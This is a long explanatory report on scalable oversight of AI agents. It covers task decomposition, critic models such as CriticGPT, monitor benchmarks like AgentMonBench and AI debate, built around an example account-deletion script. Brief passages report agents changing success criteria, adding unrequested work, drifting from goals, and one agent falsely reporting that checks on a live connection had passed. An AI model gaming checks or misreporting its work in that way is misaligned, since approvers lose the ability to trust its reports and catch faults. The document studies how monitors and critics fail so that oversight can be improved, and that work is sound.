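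One test task resembles working out where a card ends up after 32 identical shuffles. If one shuffle moves the card at position x to position σ(x), then σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)). The model can therefore compute where 16 shuffles take the card, and then where 16 more take it from there. Repeated halving reduces the problem to single shuffles, which are easy to look up.

On five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the tasks, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

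Proponents of decomposition expect that people can split a hard question into easier ones. To compare two transit designs, for example, a person might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. They could split the question about cost further, into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the model is meant to learn these from the person.

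An inefficient split is acceptable in training as long as it helps at all, and the trained model no longer needs it. An approver has to split each new proposal while the agent waits, so an inefficient split may take more time than it saves.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method for cases where a user can't easily rate an agent's work. The user first trains an agent on an easier task, and that agent then helps the user rate the work of a more capable one. Repeating this should let the user train agents on increasingly difficult tasks.

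"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (Leike et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel. The user combines the results into a rating, which is used to train the novel-writing agent.

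In logical notation, this extends reward modelling from problems of the form ∃x φ(x) to those of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). One agent proposes a behaviour x, another provides assistance y, and the user evaluates x with the help of y. If x is a program, y could be an input that might make it fail, so the user depends on how well the second agent finds such inputs.

The split also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses whether the novel's plot makes sense, training may produce novels whose plots don't. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could look for aspects the split leaves out. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assisting agents would lead to larger ones as the process repeats.

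### What counts as a part of a proposal

Developers already review work in parts. An agent's plan lists separate steps, and a large code change can be split into a stack of pull requests, small changes that each build on the previous one. An organisation can also check different aspects of a proposal separately.

| | Plan | Stacked pull requests | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | A step the agent intends to take | A small code change | An aspect of the whole proposal, such as its tests, permissions or effects on data |
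| Who usually chooses the parts | The agent | The agent or a developer | A developer or the organisation |
| Who can judge a part | The approver | A different reviewer for each change | A specialist, a model or an automated test |
| How to combine the results | Check that the steps work together | Test the finished stack | Weigh the findings against each other |

Plans and stacked pull requests divide a proposal into pieces that an approver can review one by one. Separate checks divide it by aspect, as in the example of the novel. Someone who checks effects on data follows the data through every step and ignores the rest, which makes it easier to find faults in how two steps handle the same data.

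### The deletion plan in parts

The plan in the account-deletion example has three steps, which select, archive and delete the accounts. An approver could ask one question about each:

- Does "no login in two years" select only inactive customers?
- Does the archive step copy the selected accounts?
- Does the deletion step remove those accounts without leaving stray records behind?

The question about logins can expose Fault A, the deletion of paying customers who never log in. A reviewer who answers only this question is more likely to look at a sample of the selected accounts and notice recent payments.

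The other two answers are both yes, so the approver may accept the plan and miss Fault B, the deletion of invoices that were never archived. In iterated amplification, the person who combines the answers should catch such a fault, but they can't if both answers are only "yes". They need to know what each step does. If one answer is "copies accounts" and the other is "deletes accounts and invoices", they can easily see that the invoices are deleted without being copied.

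Checking how steps combine can take longer than checking the steps themselves. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 steps make 3 pairs and 12 steps make 66. Some faults involve three or more steps. Debate has a similar problem with long arguments, in which every step can look sound even though the whole argument is wrong.

An approver can reduce the work by comparing only steps that affect the same data. If 4 of the 12 steps touch billing records, that leaves 6 pairs to compare. They can also run the whole script on a copy of the database, then check what is missing. Neither approach catches every fault, but an approver can find one like the missing invoices without examining every combination.

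### When any part can stop the plan

Suppose reviewers check a good plan in 12 parts, wrongly reject each part 2% of the time, and stop the plan if they reject any part. If their mistakes are independent, the plan gets through with probability 0.98¹², or about 78.5%, so they wrongly stop it about 21.5% of the time. To lower that to 2%, they would have to reduce the rate of wrong rejections for each part to about 0.17%.

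One remedy is to stop the plan only if reviewers reject at least two parts, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 2.3%. But a fault like Fault A may be visible in only one part. Even if the reviewer of that part always catches it, the plan goes ahead about 80% of the time, because usually nobody rejects any of the other 11 parts.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to combine overseers' judgements by adding up scores instead of counting rejections. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The system sums the differences between each overseer's two scores to get a penalty Δ, then chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness and λ sets the penalty's weight. One mild concern may not block a useful action, but several mild concerns or one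 very large one can.

For plans and code, sending back only the rejected part is often simpler. A false alarm then requires reconsidering only one step rather than the whole plan. The approver should still check the revised step against the others, since correcting one part can create a new fault in how they fit together.

### Experiments with people

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which is separate from their experiment on persuasive answers. The researchers asked 30 Python programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming competitions. In one condition, a model had first reorganised each program into short functions and described the purpose of each, without changing the program's outputs on the tests.

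Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the reorganised programs, compared with 30.0% of the originals. Experts repaired 90%, compared with 56.7%. Non-experts reached the same average test score in 12 minutes rather than 40. Splitting helped most with hard problems and made little difference to easy ones.

A good split can even reveal a fault in how parts interact. One program was meant to solve a puzzle about doors that affect each other. The reorganised version contained the functions `toggle_doors` and `toggle_single_door`, which showed that the program wrongly treated each door as independent.

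But every program in the experiment was faulty, and participants had to repair it, so the results can't show whether splitting helps people tell good programs from bad ones, or how often it leads them to reject good ones. Participants also had much more time than most approvers do.

More recent experiments with people's judgements are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answer them. People supplied answers where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers into a final one. They tested this on the questions the model was least sure about. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on difficult exam questions. Each gain was measured on about 30 questions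 at most.

On three sets of questions about detecting deception, accuracy didn't improve. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split the subject of a conversation into parts and left out the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. An approver could have the same problem if an agent splits a request to send a file into questions about the file's format and the recipient's address but leaves out whether the user wanted to share its contents.

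Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall purpose. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with subtasks. But on questions about whether an agent's detailed plan was safe, groups with subtasks missed 15.1% of the unsafe plans, compared with 10.3% without them, though they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans.

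A likely reason is that people accepted the model's answers to the subtasks. On questions the model got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. An approver who confirms such answers is still approving an AI's work, only in smaller pieces. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

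Listing an agent's steps isn't enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked a computer-use agent's work using a long list of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors with large effects. Such a list divides up the agent's work, but the approver still has to figure out what to check at each step.

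### Who chooses the parts

An agent that writes its own plan also decides which facts the approver sees together. It could describe copying and deletion in one step called "archive and remove old accounts", or put them ten steps apart. Either choice could make missing invoices harder to notice, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Letting approvers choose how to split a proposal may not solve this. When Wen and colleagues asked people which of two ways of splitting a program would help more, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of how people repaired programs. This suggests that developers should test which splits help reviewers rather than choose the ones that look clear.

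An organisation can also choose some of the review questions before the agent writes a proposal. For every deletion, it might ask what the script selects, what it copies, what it removes and how someone could restore the data. The agent then can't avoid those questions through the way it divides the proposal. A fixed list covers only the problems somebody has thought of, so a second model or a colleague should still look for what is missing.

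### Supervising through the plan

Many developers now do much of their supervision at the planning stage. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using coding agents on their own projects and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Developers revised plans repeatedly before letting an agent start, and some asked a second model to criticise the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues use the term "co-planning" for working out a plan with the agent, including when the developer supplies part of the solution.

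Developers wrote down what the agent should and should not do. They also divided work into smaller units than they would have when coding by hand, and gave each unit a clear end point. Some then ran separate reviews for security and data loss, missing tests, and unnecessary complexity, because a single review covering everything produced generic advice.

Some developers said that good planning let them leave agents alone for long periods. But Park and colleagues didn't measure whether more planning leads to fewer errors, and they chose the discussions that contained the most material about supervision. Their study shows how some committed users work rather than what works best. Another reason for caution is that people in the experiment with everyday tasks trusted plausible but flawed plans almost as often as correct ones.

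Supervision can start even earlier, with the requirements. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guided a model as it wrote requirements for a website, and the results matched what they wanted more closely than those of the comparison methods. But the experiment doesn't fully test supervision of the code, and an agent could still build something different from the requirements.

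The same gap exists between a plan and its execution. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, because "some things get compressed, or it fills them in by guessing". The developer noticed these gaps only when reviewing the result. Other developers described agents that changed the criteria for success, added work nobody had asked for or drifted away from the goal over a long session. Even if an agent carries out each step of a 12-step plan faithfully 98% of the time, it will depart from the plan at least once in about 21.5% of cases.

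Approvers can narrow the gap by turning parts of the plan into conditions that software can check. One developer used the rule "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". For the deletion script, one condition could be that it deletes a record only if the archive contains a copy. This would stop the script before it deleted the invoices, even if nobody had thought about invoices when they approved the plan. The condition wouldn't prevent Fault A, because the script would be doing what the plan says. The approver still has to find that fault in the plan.

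### Which proposals decompose well

Decomposition suits proposals whose parts have clear purposes and few connections to each other. A large code change is a good candidate if developers can divide it into small pull requests that each work and have their own tests. A data migration is too, if someone can list what each step reads, copies and deletes, which makes the connections between steps specific enough to check.

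Decomposition works less well when the problem lies in the purpose of the whole proposal. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the user permits the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who compares the contents of the file with the user's original restriction can see that the agent shouldn't send it. The lack of improvement on deception questions suggests that splitting such a request into routine checks could distract the reviewer from the main question.

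Reviewing a proposal in parts also takes time. If a 400-line script takes two hours to check, eight people could each check an eighth of it in 15 minutes. That is still two hours of work in total, and someone then has to check how the parts fit together. A permission prompt leaves no time for this, so an organisation would have to choose the review questions in advance and have software answer most of them.

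## Critique: a model that points out faults to the approver

Reviewing a proposal in parts works only if someone asks the right questions about each part. A critic model looks for faults itself, so the approver only has to confirm them. An approver might need an hour to discover that a script deletes invoices it never archived, but only a minute to confirm it once a comment points to the two lines involved.

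### How a critic works

A critic reads the request and the proposed work, then writes comments about possible problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. The critic warned that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, and suggested a safer method. A programmer can verify this in seconds, even if they would never have thought of it.

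*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier critic, which OpenAI trained to imitate critiques that people had written of a model's summaries. The critic also learned to estimate whether a summary contained any flaw and whether a particular critique was valid and helpful.

The researchers then asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top. The second group could adopt a critique with one click and edit it, and they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

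Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to make hard to notice. People working alone found 27% of these flaws, and people with the critic found 45%. The extra critiques weren't just noise, since the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. But even with the critic, people missed 55% of the planted flaws, on a task that Saunders and colleagues describe as not very hard for people.

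### Faults a model detects but doesn't state

A model may be able to tell that a piece of work is bad without knowing how to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having a model write two answers to the same question and comparing two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the second used a person's judgment of how serious the model's written criticisms were. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimate contains information that its critiques leave out.

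The first method did better on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models, so making the model larger didn't seem to help it explain more of what it could detect.

Some of this gap may have causes other than hidden knowledge of faults. For example, the model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor and give a low score without noticing any particular flaw. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

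Still, the result suggests showing approvers the critic's estimate of whether a proposal is faulty, as well as its comments. If a critic estimates that a deletion script is probably faulty but can't point out a convincing fault, the estimate gives the approver a reason, which the comments alone would not, to send the script to someone who knows the database.

### CriticGPT: more bugs found, and more invented

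McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a code critic based on a model from the GPT-4 family. To create training examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, they also checked that an existing critic missed each one at least some of the time.

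The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model would score highly. The known bugs made the ratings more reliable because contractors could check whether a critique identified them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each example, so they were less rushed than an approver who has two minutes. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower performance mainly to shorter reviews, followed by missing knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order.

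Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring bugs. This is weaker evidence than the results on inserted bugs, because people had already caught the natural bugs once, and raters can prefer a critique for its style as well as its accuracy.

CriticGPT also invented problems and complained about trivial ones more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false or minor complaints. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

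predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for the people who use the critiques, and it probably differs between approvers. Someone reviewing a change to a billing system may accept ten unnecessary comments to find one serious bug, but most people answering a permission prompt probably won't read that many.

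In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented problems. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they contributed more by filtering the critic's comments than by finding bugs it had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person checked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. People who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critic gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic therefore helped people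 find errors that an earlier reviewer had missed, though part of the difference arises because people using the critic rechecked only the answers it had flagged.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and couldn't look through other files. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are common in real software. They also thought a single critique might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate. Later work found that one critique gives most of debate's benefit.

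### Right verdict, wrong reason

A critic can correctly warn that a proposal is bad but give the wrong reason. Suppose it objects to the deletion script because the script doesn't handle network errors. The approver rejects the script, the agent adds error handling, and the approver accepts the new version, which still deletes paying customers' data. The critic would still score well on a test that counted only rejections.

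*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that check for this. Experts described the errors in flawed solutions from fields including medicine, mathematics and programming. A model has to say whether a solution is flawed and identify the error the experts found. In one of the programming tests, the model has to explain what is wrong with an argument that correctly calls a program right or wrong but doesn't identify its actual errors. Results varied widely between models and subjects, so a critic's record in one field is a poor guide to its performance in another.

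### Testing help when the helper knows more

Sandwiching is a way to test whether methods such as critique help people supervise a model that knows more than they do. The name refers to the model's capability, which falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results.

Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Doctors judge the advice only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, but in the experiment doctors can still catch their mistakes.

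Their experiment with exam questions and a long story was a simplified version of this, in which known correct answers replaced the experts:

| | Exam questions | Questions about a long story |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures leave out one participant from each group of five, because these two did better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which helped them work out when to trust the model. An approver rarely gets such feedback.

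The model in this experiment was a chat assistant rather than a critic, but participants often used it to check its own claims. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation. Others asked for quotations from the story, which they could look up.

With the model's help, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% to 80% while accuracy went from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. An approver who uses a critic could similarly make better decisions but overestimate the improvement.

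A company could use the same design to test a critic for approvals. Developers who don't know the billing system would review scripts with the critic's help, and the engineers who maintain the system would score the developers' decisions. The test should include good scripts, since otherwise a critic that led developers to reject every script would get a perfect score.

### Decisions that a user should check

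CriticGPT looked at short answers, but an approver of agent work may face an entire repository or hours of activity. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced a benchmark for this called AgentMonBench. It tests models that find important decisions a user should verify, together with the evidence for them. Sun and colleagues call these models monitors, but they do much the same job as critics. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples:

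- SpecGAP removes requirements from the document that describes a piece of software, but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the document no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to the code that each break a documented behaviour while all the existing tests still pass. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might start to accept answers with a similar meaning.
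- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked. In one case, an agent that was cleaning up a session deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep.

For SilentSwap, the researchers wrote a new test for every change. Each test passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, which confirms that the behaviour changed.

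The researchers also built an evidence view that organises the material before a monitor reads it. Ordinary software, not a language model, groups the code by what it does, under what condition and with what result, and links related groups. For a session, it groups what the user asked for with what the agent did and reported. The monitor can still read the original code and messages.

The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for three of the eight models, first without the evidence view and then with it.

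| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SpecGAP: finding the missing requirements | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.481 → 0.526 |
| SilentSwap: locating the changed code | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.560 → 0.708 |
| SilentSwap: explaining the change | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.678 → 0.710 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifying the decision | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

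The view helped models find evidence more than understand it. GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at finding the changed lines but no better at explaining what had changed. In an analysis of three models that used the view, the monitor had seen the necessary evidence in most failures, including every FeedbackTrace failure, so displaying the evidence more clearly may not be enough.

These scores probably understate what current models can do, because six of the eight ran with reasoning turned off and the other two had it set low. But the main test was also easier than real review in one way, because the monitors were told that every SilentSwap example contained exactly five changes, whereas an approver doesn't know whether a proposal contains any faults.

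A separate test addressed this by mixing 50 examples that called for a warning with 50 that didn't. A critic doesn't reject anything, so a false alarm here is an unnecessary warning. On SilentSwap, the evidence view lowered GLM-5.3's miss rate from 28% to 24% and its false alarm rate from 24% to 12%. GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse on FeedbackTrace. Even with the view, it gave a warning in 84% of the cases that didn't need one, though it missed only 6% of those that did. Its two rates add up to 90%, close to the 100% that random warnings would produce.

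AgentMonBench scores models against human-reviewed labels, and other models judge many of the answers. It doesn't measure whether anyone makes better decisions after reading a monitor's findings. Sun and colleagues also tried a review system based on the evidence view on five research tasks, and it found problems that the agent otherwise didn't disclose. In one case, the agent reported that a live connection to an outside service had passed its checks, when the checks had only reused a saved response. But they ran each task once with the system and once without it, and didn't test how well users judged the results.

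### When a person and a model do better together

A person can make a model's judgements more accurate only if they are right in some cases where the model is wrong and someone can tell which cases those are. Xu and colleagues tested both conditions with more than 420 participants and GPT-5-mini, on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Choosing between the model's answer and the people's, depending on how confident each was, raised this to 69.3%.

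People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have given only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. An organisation that asks people to review only the proposals an AI is unsure about could therefore miss many of the cases where human review would help.

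Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. People were mostly adopting correct suggestions rather than catching the model's errors, so their small advantage over the model is weak evidence that this method would help an approver catch errors.

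An earlier study by Jain and colleagues (2025) had better results when people and a model checked facts together. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, these teams could outperform people or the model working alone, but just showing people the model's output often didn't help, and the type of assistance mattered. A critic that points the approver to a specific line to check may work better than one that gives a verdict, but neither study tested this for approving agents' actions.

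### Too many warnings

A critic with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if few proposals are bad. Suppose agents submit 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, and the critic has the detection and false alarm rates that GLM-5.3 had on SilentSwap with the evidence view. On average, it would flag 7.6 of the bad proposals and about 119 of the 990 good ones, so only about 1 warning in 17 would be right.

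Such a critic could still be useful. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, reviewing all 1,000 proposals would take 200 hours. Reviewing only the roughly 126 with warnings would take about 25 hours and cover 76% of the bad proposals. The rates on ordinary proposals may well differ from those on SilentSwap, so a company would need to measure them on its own work.

An approver who has dismissed 16 wrong warnings may dismiss the 17th without reading it, and the critic's warnings then become like any other permission prompt that people click through. Showing a quotation and a concrete consequence with each warning would help, since the approver could dismiss a wrong one in seconds. An organisation could also set the critic to give fewer warnings on proposals that are easy to reverse.

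### When the critic finds nothing

An approver can become less careful when the critic flags nothing. Suppose an approver working alone misses 40% of bad proposals and the critic misses 24%. If their misses are independent, and the approver recognises every correct warning and still reads everything else as carefully as before, 0.40 × 0.24 = 9.6% of bad proposals get through. If the approver instead accepts whatever the critic doesn't flag, 24% get through.

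That is still better than the approver did alone, so relying on the critic isn't always a mistake. For an approver who misses 86% of bad proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, using the critic carefully would lower the miss rate to about 21%, and relying on it completely would lower it to 24%. Such an approver adds little to the critic, which raises the question of whether a model should decide alone.

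Approvers who catch things a critic misses may do better if they note their own concerns about a plan before reading the critic's comments. Bowman and colleagues cite research in which teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasoning before trying the problem themselves. Noting concerns first takes too long for most permission prompts, but it is realistic when an agent proposes deleting customer data.

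### Critics that share the agent's blind spots

The calculation above assumes that the critic catches the agent's mistakes as often as it catches test faults. This may be too optimistic if the critic and the agent are the same model or closely related ones. If the agent fails to account for customers who never log in, a critic based on the same model probably will too. Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots among the weaknesses of using AI to oversee AI.

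A model can still find some of its own mistakes, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to point out, but that the models' ability to criticise those summaries improved even faster with size. This is encouraging for catching careless mistakes, but reviewing its work doesn't give a model facts it never had.

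A critic from a different developer may miss different errors than the agent does, but giving the critic different information is probably more useful. A critic with access to a copy of the customer database can find facts that the agent never considered. Hiding the agent's explanation of its plan from the critic at first may also help keep the critic from adopting the agent's assumptions.

A critic trained on inserted bugs can miss other kinds of mistakes. McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs people insert differ from those that models make naturally. A company that tests its critic only on inserted mistakes may therefore overestimate how many of its agents' real mistakes the critic will catch.

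### A critic for the deletion script

In the account-deletion example, Fault A (the deletion of paying customers who never log in) resembles a SpecGAP problem, because the employee asked the agent to delete "inactive" accounts without defining the word, so the agent chose a definition. A critic that reads the plan could produce the question "Do any customers use the service without logging in?" It could do this without evidence that such customers exist, because automated access is common in online services. The employee can then answer from memory or check the selected accounts.

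If the company had no such customers, the same comment would be a false alarm. A critic with access to a copy of the database could check before commenting and replace the general question with a specific warning, such as "214 of these accounts paid an invoice last month". With that warning, the employee would hardly need to understand the script to know that something was wrong.

A critic that comments on one line at a time could easily miss Fault B, the deletion of invoices that were never archived, because finding it requires comparing what the script copies with what it deletes. An evidence view that shows the two operations side by side would make this easier. The critic's comment should quote both lines so that the approver can confirm the mismatch without searching for it.

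If the critic is given only the command that runs the script, it has no more information than the approver and will probably miss both faults. The critic should therefore be able to open the script even when the approver's prompt doesn't display it.

Critique is most useful when an approver misses faults for lack of time. The critic does the long search, and the approver only has to check what it found. Critique helps less when the approver isn't paying attention. Someone who is skimming may notice a warning next to a dangerous command, but someone who approves without reading anything won't.

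When the approver doesn't understand the proposal, the critic's usefulness depends on whether it can turn the fault into a claim the approver can check. A person who knows nothing about the billing system can still understand that a paying customer is on the deletion list. But if someone tampers with a camera using physics that no human understands, a critic may detect the tampering but be unable to explain it in a way anyone can verify. The approver would then have to decide whether to trust the critic's warning, or its silence, without being able to check either.

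## Debate: two models arguing over a proposal

In a debate, two models argue for and against a proposal, and the approver judges. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. With a single critic, nobody answers the criticism, so if the critic has misread the proposal, the approver has to discover that alone.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training models on questions that people can't judge directly. It has four steps:

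1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss, and a model can win by showing that its opponent said something false. Debate rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

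In one example, two models argue about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the passport problem would have chosen Alaska. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

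In this design, people judge debates only while the model is in training. Afterwards, the model answers without a debate. An approver would instead read a debate about the proposal they are deciding on, so good results in training don't show that debate works for approval.

### Why a short debate could settle a long question

Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. The model must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent picks one that is wrong. The model splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds the argument is about a single number, which the judge can test to decide who was right.

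In the logical notation for reward modelling, a debate with a single objection has the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), and each further reply adds a quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes, and it includes everything in NP.

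The proof assumes that both debaters always find the best possible move, however much computation that requires, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since real models and people don't meet these conditions. For example, people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other can't refute.

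### A debate over the deletion script

In the account-deletion example, suppose the approver has to decide whether the script may run on the live database. The agent argues for running it, and a second model argues against.

The opponent claims the script will permanently destroy invoices. The agent replies that the script archives every account before deleting it. The opponent quotes the list of what the script archives, which doesn't include invoices. The agent accepts this but says nothing will be lost, because the billing system backs up all invoices every night. The opponent answers that somebody switched off that backup in March. The approver opens the backup settings, sees that the backup is off, and refuses the command.

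This check takes a minute and requires no understanding of the script. The approver also doesn't have to confirm that the archive leaves out invoices, because the agent had every reason to dispute this claim and didn't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a similar argument, over a pull request, that comes down to which version of a software library the live system uses.

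The models in the same debate might never mention the script's other fault, that it deletes paying customers who don't log in, because debaters can share blind spots just as an agent and its critic can. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues mathematically that debate has no real advantage over feedback from a single model when both debaters have identical training data. Giving the opponent access to the customer database would probably help, as it would with a critic.

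### When the debaters can see more than the judge

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues, for example, used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time without that rule. An approver could use the same rule by having the agent state exactly what a script will delete before the opponent responds.

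Later experiments used long stories that only the debaters could read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story and quoted passages to the judge. Such experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate, often because the adviser hides the relevant evidence. It adds that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Most approvers are in this position, although far fewer than half of their agents' proposals are bad.

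Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helps when models argue about a story the judge can't see. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding evidence rather than judging it better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding without hiding anything from the judge. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the questions directly.

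An approver who sees only a permission prompt is like the judge who can't read the story, because the approver can't see the script or the database. Debate could help by showing the approver the relevant line of the script, but a better display could do the same. Debate would probably help less if the approver had already read a short diff in full.

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with judges who lacked skill rather than information. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, five people who couldn't program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In each of two small pilots, they were right in 8 of 10 debates, compared with 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The researchers abandoned the project because the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, argued too poorly for wrong answers. One defended a wrong output by appealing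 to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning, which made the judge suspicious. The postmortem doesn't count this as evidence against debate, because an experiment on resisting skilled deception needs a model that can deceive.

### How much the first objection contributes

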